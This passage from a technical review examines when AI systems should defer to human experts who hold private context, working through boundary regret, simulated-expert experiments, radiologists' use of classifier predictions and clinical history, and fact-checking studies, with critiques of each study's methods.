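Alur and colleagues reanalyzed these guesses with a much larger class of models, all regression trees with up to five levels. Their boosted predictor was right on 72.2 percent of test photographs, compared with 67.3 percent for the best human group. It sorted the photographs into subsets of 259, 309 and 292, and within each subset the guesses of every human group, even the one without practice, still correlated with the result. Alur and colleagues infer that people supply information that no tree in the class can extract from the features.

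The predictor gave every test photograph a chance of escape of either at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. If those predictions were calibrated, at least 90 percent would be right, but only 72 percent were. The boosting had evidently overfitted its training photographs. Shallow trees might therefore still predict some of the variation in outcomes within the three subsets, and viewers who noticed the same pattern would seem to have information beyond the features. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify that the subsets are indistinguishable, so the result is consistent with private context but doesn't prove it.

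### Boundary regret

The method gives experts credit for any correlation between their judgments and the outcome, so it is open to Shah and colleagues' objection that information may not change the decision.

Let b be the model's belief about a case, meaning the probabilities it gives to the classes, and let a\* be the best action under that belief. After the expert gives the answer m, the belief becomes b_m. Write r_a(b) for the expected reward of action a under belief b. The boundary regret is

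BR(x, m) = max_a r_a(b_m) − r_{a\*}(b_m),

the loss from sticking with a\* after hearing m.

Boundary regret, averaged over the answers the expert might give, equals the value of asking. The updated beliefs average back to b, so the hospital can expect the same reward from a\* whether or not it asks. Any gain from asking must therefore come from switching to a better action.

For Radiologist 1 and the 148 X-rays, the chance of disease is 72 percent before the radiologist answers, so the best answer is "positive". A "yes" from the radiologist doesn't change the best answer. A "no" lowers the chance of disease to 48.6 percent, so "negative" is right 51.4 percent of the time, and the boundary regret is 0.029. The radiologist says "no" on 35 of the 148 images, so the average boundary regret over all of them is 0.0068, or one image in 148, which is the margin by which the radiologist beat the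 models.

Now suppose a false alarm is c times as bad as a miss. The best answer is then "positive" whenever the chance of disease is above c / (1 + c). A radiologist's answer can change the decision only if this threshold lies between the chance of disease after a "no" and the chance after a "yes". On these images, c must therefore be between 0.94 and 3.7 for radiologist 1, between 1.45 and 3.5 for radiologist 2, and between 0.88 and 2.9 for radiologist 3.

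In medicine, a miss is often worse than a false alarm. If it is at least a fifth worse, none of the three radiologists can improve the decision on these images, and the hospital should always follow the models. The lower limits are uncertain, since a rate of 17 in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds. But if a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the radiologists are quite useful. Following radiologist 1 is then as bad as 65 misses, compared with 84 for calling every image positive.

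### The same readers under three reward schemes

For their 25 pairs of reader and condition, Shah and colleagues used a publicly available X-ray classifier and the five radiologists whose votes had defined the ground truth in CheXpert. Within each pair, they correlated the estimated boundary regret across about 350 images with how much the reader's answer improved the predicted probability of the true class.

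| Reward for a correct positive and a correct negative | Answer "positive" above a risk of | Average correlation | Pairs with any decision value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| 5 and 1 | 17% | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| 1 and 5 | 83% | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

In these pairs, information was associated with decision value only when the rewards were equal. Under the third scheme, the model's predicted risk was seldom near the 83 percent threshold, so a reader's input could rarely move it across. Even among the 10 percent of images on which the reader and model disagreed most, 97 percent had no estimated decision value.

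A reader's informativeness seems to become a poor guide to decision value when the costs are unequal. Shah and colleagues say that the correlation "inverts", which is too strong because the second figure is practically zero and the third rests on seven pairs. When they repeated the analysis with six versions of the classifier and eight readers, the average correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056.

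Their comparison of ways to choose images for review shows the practical consequence. The table gives the gain in reward, averaged over all images, when a radiologist has time to review only a fifth of them.

| Images chosen by | Equal rewards | Correct positive worth 5 | Correct negative worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | under 0.01 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | under 0.01 |
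| Information the reader is likely to add | 0.092 | 0.129 | under 0.01 |
| A simple learned deferral rule | 0.070 | 0.188 | under 0.01 |
| Chance | 0.076 | 0.109 | under 0.01 |

Choosing images by the information a reader would add was only slightly better than choosing at random. Choosing by closeness to the threshold, which requires no knowledge of the reader, did much better. Choosing by expected boundary regret was clearly best with equal rewards, though a learned deferral rule based on a small decision tree came close, at 0.152.

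When Shah and colleagues ranked images as if errors were equally bad, although a correct positive was worth five, the gain fell from 0.191 to about 0.125. That ranking had no images in common with the one that used the correct values.

However, the gains with equal rewards are suspiciously large. Reviewing a fifth of the images raised accuracy by 16 points, so at least four in five of the reviewed images must have gone from wrong to right. Reviewing a random half raised it by 20 points, which suggests that reviewing everything would add about 40 and that the model alone was right at most 60 percent of the time. Yet the rewards under the second scheme imply that only about 15 percent of the labels were positive, so answering "negative" to everything would have been right about 85 percent of the time.

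The likely explanation is a badly placed threshold. Shah and colleagues adjusted the classifier with a method that makes its probabilities more or less extreme but cannot move any of them across 50 percent. For reviewed images, they fitted a new regression that included the reader's answer and could also correct the overall level of the probabilities. Reviewed images therefore benefited from both the reader and the correction, while the other images had neither. The published figures don't show how much of the gain came from the reader. In their own simulation, shifting the model's probabilities produced false boundary regret in about half of the cases where the true value was zero. A fairer test would apply the same correction to every image before anyone reviews it.

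### Applying the costs after the partition

These problems affect the estimates but not the definition. A positive covariance still doesn't guarantee that the expert's answer can change the best action. In group A of the three-group example, an expert who says "yes" whenever the cue appears would let the regression cut the squared error by 17 percent, but "no" is more likely to be correct whatever the expert says.

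Most of the earlier method is still usable despite this objection. When the expert answers yes or no, a nonzero covariance means the outcome is more common after one answer than after the other. For any threshold between those two rates, the answer changes the best decision. A nonzero covariance therefore shows that the expert is useful for some range of costs, and boundary regret shows whether the hospital's own costs fall within that range. The partition doesn't depend on costs, so a hospital can build it once, estimate the two rates in each subset, and compare them with its threshold.

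Alur and colleagues did something close to this with the emergency patients. They used trees with up to three levels to divide the patients into seven subsets based on the nine inputs and the bleeding score. Among 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the subsets, but adding those decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance.

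They then considered every rule that, for each subset, admits everyone, discharges everyone, or leaves the decision to the physician. With seven subsets there are 3⁷, or 2,187, such rules, and a hospital can choose among them according to how it weighs the errors. One rule consults the physician in a single subset and decides the other 86 percent of cases automatically. It admits 97.4 percent of patients who go on to have an adverse outcome and 53.6 percent of those who don't. The physicians admitted 99.7 and 77.0 percent of these groups, respectively.

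Most of that large cut in needless admissions doesn't require a physician. Admitting everyone with a bleeding score above 2 gives about 97 and 57 percent in the full data. The remaining difference is about 14 of the test patients, and Alur and colleagues compared all 2,187 rules on those same patients, so some of it is probably luck. The rule also falls short of the 99 percent sensitivity recommended in guidelines. A more cautious rule automates decisions only for the highest-risk subset, 7.6 percent of patients. It matches the physicians' error rates exactly because they had admitted all of those patients.

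## Simulations in which the researcher knows the private context

Nobody recorded what the bleeding patients' doctors knew, so researchers can't check a deferral rule for those patients against the truth. In a simulation, the researcher hides some information from the model, gives it to a simulated expert, and chooses how well that expert uses it. The researcher then knows where the expert is more accurate and can check whether a learned rule finds those inputs.

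### Three simulated decision-makers

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, took features and outcomes from two real data sets but simulated the decision-makers, because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

| | COMPAS (criminal defendants) | Heritage Health (patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the defendant reoffends | Whether the Charlson index, a score for other illnesses, is above zero |
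| Features | Prior charges, type and degree of charge, age, sex | Age, sex, lab tests, prescriptions, insurance claims |
| Extra input for the decision-maker | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | Code for the patient's primary condition |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Model's error rate | 29% | 21% |
| Decision-maker's error rate | 24% | 16% |

The model and the decision-maker were both small neural networks, and they differed mainly in the decision-maker's extra input, which was unusually helpful. Violent reoffending is part of the outcome, so a decision-maker who learns of it already knows the outcome, which no judge could know at a bail hearing. The Charlson index is calculated from a patient's diagnoses, so the condition code also reveals part of the index.

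Madras and colleagues tested three versions of the decision-maker. The accurate one was the network as trained. For the biased one, they changed the training to widen the gap in error rates between black and other defendants, or between patients over and under 70. For the inconsistent one, they reversed 30 percent of the answers for defendants of below-average age in the first data set and for men in the second. These reversals made the inconsistent version less accurate overall than the model, despite its extra information.

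The inconsistent decision-maker is the most realistic of the three, given how often experts with more information have been less accurate than formulas. Suppose that half of the defendants are younger, and that before the reversals the decision-maker was 76 percent accurate in both age groups, compared with 71 percent for the model. The reversals lower the decision-maker's accuracy to about 60 percent on younger defendants and 68 percent overall. A rule that sends the older defendants to the decision-maker and the younger ones to the model would still be 73.5 percent accurate.

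Madras and colleagues compared two ways of training a system to hand cases to a decision-maker. Rejection learning uses Chow's fixed cost and hands over the cases where the model is least sure. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost with the decision-maker's actual loss on each past case. A simple version of either method sets two cut-offs on the model's risk score and hands over every case in between. This cannot work for the inconsistent decision-maker, because it treats a younger and an older defendant with the same score alike. For that decision-maker, the researchers trained a network that also used the features when choosing whether to defer.

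With the inconsistent decision-maker, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral, and its best versions beat both the model and the decision-maker. It deferred more often in the subgroup where the decision-maker's answers were not reversed. On the COMPAS data, roughly the first 40 percent of the cases it deferred improved the system's accuracy. Under rejection learning, deferring the first tenth of cases was not much more useful than deferring the last tenth.

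The other two decision-makers mattered more for fairness. One was already accurate, so learning to defer to it helped mostly by making error rates more equal. The other was biased, and the learned rule usually deferred fewer than a fifth of cases to it, at different rates for black and other defendants.

So a rule can learn to avoid an expert's processing error when that error varies with a recorded feature, here age or sex. This is weaker evidence that a rule can find where private context helps, because Madras and colleagues did not separately check whether the system deferred more often where the extra input was most informative.

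### Expert skill without private context

Mozannar and Sontag tested their single-network method on a wider range of tasks, but few of them involved private context.

| Task | Expert | Private context |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) | Simulated: perfect or nearly so on some classes, guesses on the rest | None |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with human labels | Real people who saw the same photographs | None |
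| Tweets, sorted into hate speech, offensive or neither | Simulated: accuracy depends on the tweet's dialect | None intended |
| Chest X-rays | Simulated: more accurate if the image shows support devices | Only as a rationale |
| Chest X-rays with the left side hidden from the model | The same simulated expert | Yes, in effect |

In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, the expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five, so it was right about 55 percent of the time. The classifier alone was right 90.5 percent of the time. Together they reached 93.4 percent with the joint method and 92.5 percent with two separately trained models. With only 2,000 training images, the gap was much wider: the joint method reached 70 percent and the separate models 62 percent. Mozannar and Sontag also used their knowledge of the expert to train a rule that sent images from the expert's five perfect classes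 to the expert. It reached only 90.6 percent because it ignored the classifier's confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag's own implementation of the 2017 method never deferred usefully here unless the expert was perfect on at least eight of the ten classes. The large network's training loss fell to nearly zero, so consulting the expert never appeared worthwhile.

Mozannar and Sontag drew each human label at random from the answers of about fifty people per photograph. These labels were correct 95.2 percent of the time. The human and classifier together reached 96.3 percent with the joint method, but only 95.1 percent with two separate models, no better than the human alone. The people saw nothing that the classifier didn't, so the gain came from a difference in skill.

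The tweets show how a simulation can include private context without anyone noticing. The simulated expert was right with a fixed probability, such as 0.9, for every tweet in a given dialect. If the text of some tweets fits two labels equally well, an expert who is still right about them 90 percent of the time must know something beyond the text.

For the X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag reasoned that a patient with support devices may have a medical history that the expert knows. They made the expert more accurate on those images, for example 100 percent instead of 70, but did not simulate the history itself. The devices are visible in the image, so a rule can be trained to detect them. The joint method's AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of two separate models. AUROC measures how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the expert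 was 70 percent accurate on every image, modeling the expert was no better than using the classifier's confidence, as the theory predicts.

Mozannar and Sontag point out that a good enough classifier could learn these labels from the image alone. They therefore hid the left side of every X-ray from the model but left the expert's accuracy unchanged, as if the expert could see the whole image. Every method did worse, but the joint method still did best. This is their closest test of private context, but the expert's accuracy depended only on the support devices, not on what the hidden side contained.

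### Experts whose accuracy changes over time

These experiments are more than five years old. In them, the expert never changes, the system must accept the expert's answer as given, and nobody can choose what the expert sees. Work from 2026 relaxes all three assumptions.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. If fatigue explains the difference, processing error grows during the day while the private context stays the same. The optimal deferral rule then depends on the time of day as well as the input.

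Mou and colleagues learn such a rule with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. The network receives each case's features and whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred, and produces the "defer" output. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The network raised the pair's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with a rule that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could be due to chance.

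Most of the gain came from learning the shape of the curve, which was the same in training and testing. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. A hospital is unlikely to know in advance how a doctor's accuracy will vary on a given day. Changes as large as those in the experiment also seem rare, at least in this task. Only 18 of 2,571 annotators lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session, and the three in the experiment came from those 18. In a separate test on X-rays, Mou and colleagues found that realistic drift was too small to change the deferral decision over a week, so they amplified it.

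### Correcting the answer instead of accepting it

Ordinary deferral wastes an expert whose errors are predictable, such as a forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let the system correct the answer. If the system's own prediction is h and the expert answers M, the final prediction is

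M + Δ(M − h),

where Δ is a formula, cubic in their experiments, that the system learns from past answers and fixes before it asks.

Suppose the expert in the earlier example, who rounds X and U to plus or minus one, also has an erratic component with variance 0.3. Leaving aside the noise that nobody can predict, the mean squared error is 1 for the algorithm and about 1.11 for the expert. The best deferral rule uses the expert only where rounding X does little harm, which lowers the error to about 0.90. Moving every prediction 47 percent of the way from the algorithm's answer to the expert's lowers the error to about 0.63.

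The system has to learn the correction while deciding whether to pay for more answers. Early on, a poor correction can make a useful expert look too expensive. If the system then stops consulting that expert, it gets no more answers that could reveal the mistake. Montreuil and colleagues therefore give a selection bonus to experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good. On three streams of weather data and one synthetic stream, their method's total cost, including fees, was 2 to 7 percent lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged.

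The experts were simulated sensors and trained models, and the task was to predict a number. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less to correct than a number does.

### Buying information for the expert

A hospital might send a patient to one doctor with a scan or to another without it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, before seeing what the source contains. For each expert, the system finds the source with the lowest expected loss plus fee, with buying nothing as one of the options. It then picks the expert with the lowest sum. An expert who is worse unaided can be the right choice if the information helps that expert enough.

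Learning these expected losses would take a lot of data if every training case needed every source. The proposed method uses one unaided expert as a reference, because that expert's errors are known for all past cases. For every other combination of expert and source, it estimates the error rate separately for cases the reference gets right and cases the reference gets wrong. If those rates are 10 and 60 percent, and the reference is wrong 20 percent of the time, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20 percent.

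Montreuil and colleagues tested this on fraud detection and on FEVER, a set of factual claims that language models checked with or without retrieved passages. Their method had the lowest average loss at every level of fees when all sources were available in training. The margins were small, such as 0.576 against 0.584 on FEVER, and the researchers measured them on development data they had also used for tuning.

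More information can also make an expert less accurate. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) simulated people with statistical models that used either some or all of the features. In the two-class version, revealing the remaining features only in the 30 percent of cases chosen by a learned rule gave higher accuracy than always revealing them. Real people judging whether emails were fraudulent were right about 79 percent of the time unaided and 76 percent when they always saw a model's prediction. Good's result on free information implies that these losses must come from how the simulated and real people used the extra information.

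### What the researcher has to assume

In a simulation, the researcher decides how often the expert has private context, how much it helps, and which features go with it. The choice of features alone can reverse the result. If the inconsistent decision-maker has the same number of reversed answers, but they are spread evenly over younger and older defendants, its overall accuracy is still 68 percent and it has the same private context, but it is less accurate than the model in both age groups. A rule based on age should then never defer, so the gain of 2.5 points disappears. Madras and colleagues tied the errors to age by design, and only data on real decisions can show whether a judge's mistakes are related to anything in the file.

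Simulated experts may also use their private context better than real experts do. The decision-maker in the COMPAS experiment learned to use its extra input from thousands of cases with both that input and the outcome on record, whereas a doctor who hears an odd remark from a patient has no such records to learn from.

A hospital that recorded patients' remarks could give them to its model. Researchers who start from real data can hide from the model only what somebody has recorded, such as a diagnosis code or half of an X-ray. Researchers who simulate the remarks have to assume how often patients make them, how often a remark should change the decision, and whether the patients who make them have similar records.

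## Experiments that vary what the expert is shown

A researcher who has recorded information that the model never received can test real experts instead of simulated ones. The researcher shows the experts this information in a random subset of cases and withholds it in the rest. The difference in their accuracy between the two sets of cases reflects both how useful the information is and how well they use it.

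### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists always saw the image and, depending on the condition, also saw a classifier's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The classifier, CheXpert, was trained only on images, so the history was private context, even though it was all in a hospital file. Developers find such text hard to collect for training because privacy rules require someone to review it by hand.

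Most of the radiologists read each patient once. To see how the predictions changed individual judgments, Agarwal and colleagues also had 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. Another 35 read 50 patients first without the predictions and then with them.

For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of several findings and said whether each needed follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. To set the standard, five chest specialists read every X-ray together with the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50 percent. A radiologist's error is the absolute difference between their probability and this verdict, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The average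 error was 0.22.

| Information added | Distance from the classifier's prediction | Distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's predictions | 18.3% smaller | No significant change |
| Clinical history | No significant change | 4.0% smaller |

The classifier was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have agreed more with the specialists if they had copied its predictions. Instead, they moved part of the way towards the predictions and were no more accurate on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the classifier was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out.

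The history helped, but only by slightly less than one percentage point. It could have helped a little in every case or a lot in a few. The main analysis breaks down the effect of the classifier's predictions by type of case but gives only an average for the history, so a hospital couldn't use the analysis to identify the patients whose history a radiologist most needs to read.

A radiologist and the classifier could do better together than either did alone. A formula that combined the classifier's score with the judgment of a radiologist who had seen the patient's history reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the classifier alone.

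### A standard set by specialists

Agarwal and colleagues relied on a panel because many chest findings have no definitive test. Where tests exist, hospitals tend to run them only after a radiologist has seen something suspicious, so the results again have the selective labels problem.

A panel seems a reasonable way to judge the classifier's advice, which the specialists never saw, but is less suitable for judging the history, which they did see. If a referring doctor writes "pneumonia?" on the request, and the note makes everyone who reads it a little more likely to call a doubtful shadow an opacity, participants who saw the note will agree more often with the specialists, whether or not the patient had pneumonia. Some of the 4 percent may come from this effect. The panel standard also puts the classifier at a disadvantage, because it was scored against verdicts based partly on information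 it never received.

The results held when Agarwal and colleagues changed the standard by using the other participants' judgments, leaving out doubtful cases, or counting a finding as present when the average was at least 30 percent. All of these standards still rely on radiologists' opinions, so they can't rule out a shared reaction to the notes.

*CheXthought* (2026) is a collection of readers' written reasoning about 50,312 chest X-rays. Readers who mentioned the clinical context were right 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.9 percent for those who did not. The benefit was largest for a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and lung opacity, where the request for the scan often names or strongly implies the diagnosis. Image by image, the average advantage was only 1.4 points, and context helped on 29.4 percent of images and hurt on 26.7 percent. Readers chose whether to mention the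 context, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison. Still, if context hurts almost as often as it helps, that would explain why Agarwal and colleagues found such a small average effect.

### Why accurate advice did not help

Agarwal and colleagues trace the wasted advice to two errors. The radiologists gave the classifier's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from an image they had already read. The model behind this conclusion is

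log(odds after advice) = b · log(k) + d · log(odds before advice),

where k is the factor by which the prediction changes the odds of the finding. For someone who combines the evidence correctly, b and d are both 1, and k takes account of what that person already knows. The version that best fits the radiologists has b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, with a k that ignores everything they had seen for themselves.

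An example shows how the errors affect a radiologist's estimate. Suppose 10 percent of patients have an opacity. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, reads the history and puts the chance at 20 percent. The classifier predicts 40 percent. Compared with the 10 percent base rate, that prediction raises the odds sixfold, from 1:9 to 6:9. A radiologist who mistakes it for independent evidence would multiply their own odds of 1:4 by six and arrive at 60 percent. But if the prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the correct estimate is still 20 percent.

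Giving the classifier too little weight reduces the effect of this mistake. With b at 0.26, the factor of six shrinks to 1.6, and the radiologist's estimate is 28 percent (taking d as 1 for simplicity). But the same low weight causes an error when the classifier gives 1 percent because of something in the image that the radiologist overlooked. The correct estimate is then about 2 percent, and the radiologist's is 12 percent.

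| Classifier's prediction | Radiologist before | Right answer | Independent evidence, full weight | Independent evidence, weight 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, from the same shadow | 20% | 20% | 60% | 28% |
| 1%, from something overlooked | 20% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The advice worsens the first judgment and improves the second, though by far less than it could. This matches the data, where uncertain predictions did harm and confident negative predictions helped.

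Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who give their own judgment full weight, and whose only error is giving too little weight to advice, never decide worse with advice, because they adjust in the right direction but not far enough. The harm comes from double counting the image that the expert and the model share. In 22.5 percent of the readings, the correct adjustment and the one that ignores this overlap pointed in opposite directions. In those readings, seeing the prediction raised the average error by 0.042, while using it correctly would have lowered the error by 0.085.

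### When advice drowns out private clues

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a general account of when this happens. For squared error and similar losses,

gain from advice = value of what the advice adds − penalty for misusing it.

How much the AI's advice adds depends on how much of it the person already knew. In the paper's model, the person and the AI each average a set of equally good clues. Some clues are in both sets, but the person treats the two averages as if they had none in common.

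Suppose a doctor has eight clues and an AI has four. Each clue is off by an independent error with a variance of 1, and there is no other information. The doctor alone has an expected squared error of 1/8.

| AI's clues that the doctor already has | Doctor alone | Doctor with advice, counting shared clues twice | Doctor with advice, used correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
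| 2 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.125 |

When the doctor already has all four of the AI's clues, the advice adds no new information but still changes the doctor's judgment, because those clues are now counted twice. The doctor's four private clues made up half of the judgment before the advice and make up a third after it. Even accurate advice can therefore harm someone with private context, by repeating shared information until it outweighs what only they know.

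In the paper's model, a weak AI does harm at moderate overlap, while a strong one helps because its new clues outweigh the double counting. At high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement. If AI keeps improving and people keep double counting, the AI alone eventually beats the assisted person, even if that person still has clues the AI lacks. The danger for classification is smaller than it appears from these figures, because the radiologist whose estimate moves from 20 to 28 percent still says "no".

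### A deferral rule that reads one number

Since the radiologists used the predictions badly, Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether each X-ray should go to the classifier alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. Their rule uses only the classifier's predicted probability. At each probability, they estimated the average loss under each arrangement, added $10 for a radiologist's time if the arrangement used one, and chose the arrangement with the lowest total. They inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss.

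For airspace opacity, the rule gives almost every case to the classifier if a miss costs less than $100. Radiologists never handle more than about 51 percent of cases, however expensive a miss is, and they handle most of those without seeing the prediction. The rule lowers the losses from wrong decisions and saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with sending every case to unassisted radiologists. It would always show the prediction to a perfectly rational radiologist, so it withholds predictions only because of human error.

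This is a deferral rule with a single feature. Unlike a rule based on uncertainty alone, it uses the radiologists' record at each score, but it treats all images with the same score alike. It would therefore merge groups B and C of the three-group example. A rule that also used the image might separate them.

Later work has not filled this gap. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses the radiologists' data for the same three-way choice but, to keep the options simple, leaves out every reading made with the history, so the comparison excludes the recorded private context.

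### When advice crowds out the history

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an INSEAD working paper, describes a more direct way for experts to lose private context. Radiologists again read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history most improved their agreement with a fully informed benchmark in the cases where its measured value was greatest. When the AI's prediction appeared next to the history, this relationship reversed, and radiologists moved farther from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

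Some of the history's loss of influence is rational. Suppose the image supplies four units of evidence and the history one, so the history should get 20 percent of the weight. If the AI helps the radiologist get a fifth unit from the image, the history should get only 17 percent. The actual reduction in the history's contribution was about 2.6 times what this kind of calculation implies, which in the example would leave the history with 11 percent of the weight.

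The radiologists were as active as before, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant average interaction between history and predictions. The two results are compatible, because averaging over many cases where the history doesn't matter can hide a loss in the cases where it does.

In the working paper, the loss appeared at every level of diagnostic ambiguity and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists. A hospital would therefore be unlikely to eliminate it with a simple rule, such as hiding the AI's prediction when an image is ambiguous or showing it only to experienced staff.

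That is an argument against rules for when to show advice. It has less force against deferral, since a radiologist who takes a deferred case without seeing the prediction can't be distracted from the history by it. If anything, it strengthens the case for keeping the radiologist and the prediction apart. It also means a hospital should be careful about which expert record it uses, because answers radiologists gave while the AI's predictions were on the screen may understate what they could contribute alone.

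### A photograph of the house

Hemmer and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a task where the private context was easy to take in. Online participants and a model each estimated the prices of 15 houses from the street, city, size, and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house. Participants made their own estimate first, then saw the model's and gave a final answer. The table shows the average error for the 101 participants who remained after exclusions.

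| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participants after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

With the model's help, only the participants who had the photograph beat the model alone by a significant margin. Their extra information let them improve on the model even though their unaided estimates were much worse than its own.

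The task is regression, though, which makes it easier than classification. Someone who thinks a house looks run-down can lower the model's price a little, but such a weak signal would seldom justify reversing a yes-or-no answer.

Hemmer and colleagues also calculate how much the model's error would fall if somebody always picked the closer of the two estimates for each house. It would fall by $42,995 without the photograph and $61,970 with it. They call this the inherent potential for complementarity and report that participants realized 34 percent of it without the photograph and 45 percent with it. The measure overstates what people can contribute, because picking the closer estimate requires knowing the true price, and even a random guesser is sometimes closer than a good model by luck. The difference of about $19,000 between the two groups is a better guide to the photograph's value.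 Participants also made some good estimates worse, which offset much of their gain. Those with the photograph reduced the error by $27,860 on houses they understood better than the model did, but increased it by $12,789 on others.

In a second experiment, people and models received the same input, 15 distorted pictures to sort into 16 classes such as dog or airplane. Participants working alone misclassified about 30 percent of the pictures, and each of two models misclassified 26.7 percent. One model was an ordinary classifier. The other, the complementary model, had also been trained on human answers so that it would do well on pictures people find hard. Participants' error rate was 24.7 percent when they worked with the ordinary model and 14.6 percent when they worked with the complementary one.

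The second gain is large, but Hemmer and colleagues had picked 15 pictures on which the two models did equally well. Over the whole test set, the complementary model had an error rate of 33.75 percent, compared with 26.66 percent for the ordinary model. Still, the experiment shows that a person and a model together can beat the model alone by a wide margin, even when the person has no private context.

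### Human accuracy at each prediction

The radiologists' deferral rule needed data on people working with and without the predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) uses only an estimate of V(x), the share of cases people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI prediction of x. The AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so it should decide the cases where this probability is larger than V(x), and people should decide the rest.

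If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are told, V can also forecast how accurate they would be if they saw only a vaguer prediction, or none. With no prediction, for example, people know only that 65 percent of the statements are true overall, so their accuracy should be V(0.65).

In the first stage of the fact-checking study, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements written from Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's predictions on the screen. Unlike the model, the participants had internet access. They reported using outside sources for 64 percent of the statements, so their private context was whatever they found on the web.

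Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, about the same as the AI's 73.3 percent. But when the AI's prediction was 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time, 12 points better than the AI. When its prediction was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to copy it. A second stage tested policies based on these results with new participants.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's prediction? | Accuracy |
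|---|---|---|
| AI, always | – | 73.3% |
| People, always | No | 68.9% |
| People, always | Yes | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced only 1.6 points of complementarity. Showing people the AI's prediction on their share of the statements added 0.2 points, which could be chance. As with the radiologists, nearly all the benefit came from deciding who should answer. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with each person's stated probability reached only 75.3 percent, so there was little left to gain from better ways of combining the two.

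The forecasts from V were all within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The largest error was for people who saw no prediction, who scored 68.9 percent instead of the forecast 67.3 percent. A likely reason is that the statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people, which the assumption behind V does not allow for.

These participants also made too little use of the AI, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they overrated themselves. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people put on the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs do the opposite. This is a guess based on two studies,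 which also differ in task and estimation method. If it is right, a hospital would need to train its staff to trust the AI more, while a fact-checking site would need to train people to be less confident in their own judgment.

Private context also takes effort to gather. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance. The effect on the quality of their information was small in this experiment, perhaps because looking something up takes less than a minute. A doctor who skips part of a conversation with a patient because the AI's prediction looks reassuring may lose more information.

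### Giving the model the missing context

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then studied what happens when the model can search the web too. They obtained predictions for 5,000 of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with and without web search, and used V from the first stage to calculate the best division of work. The table uses the probabilities that models stated when asked, which makes GPT-4o look worse than it did in the experiment.

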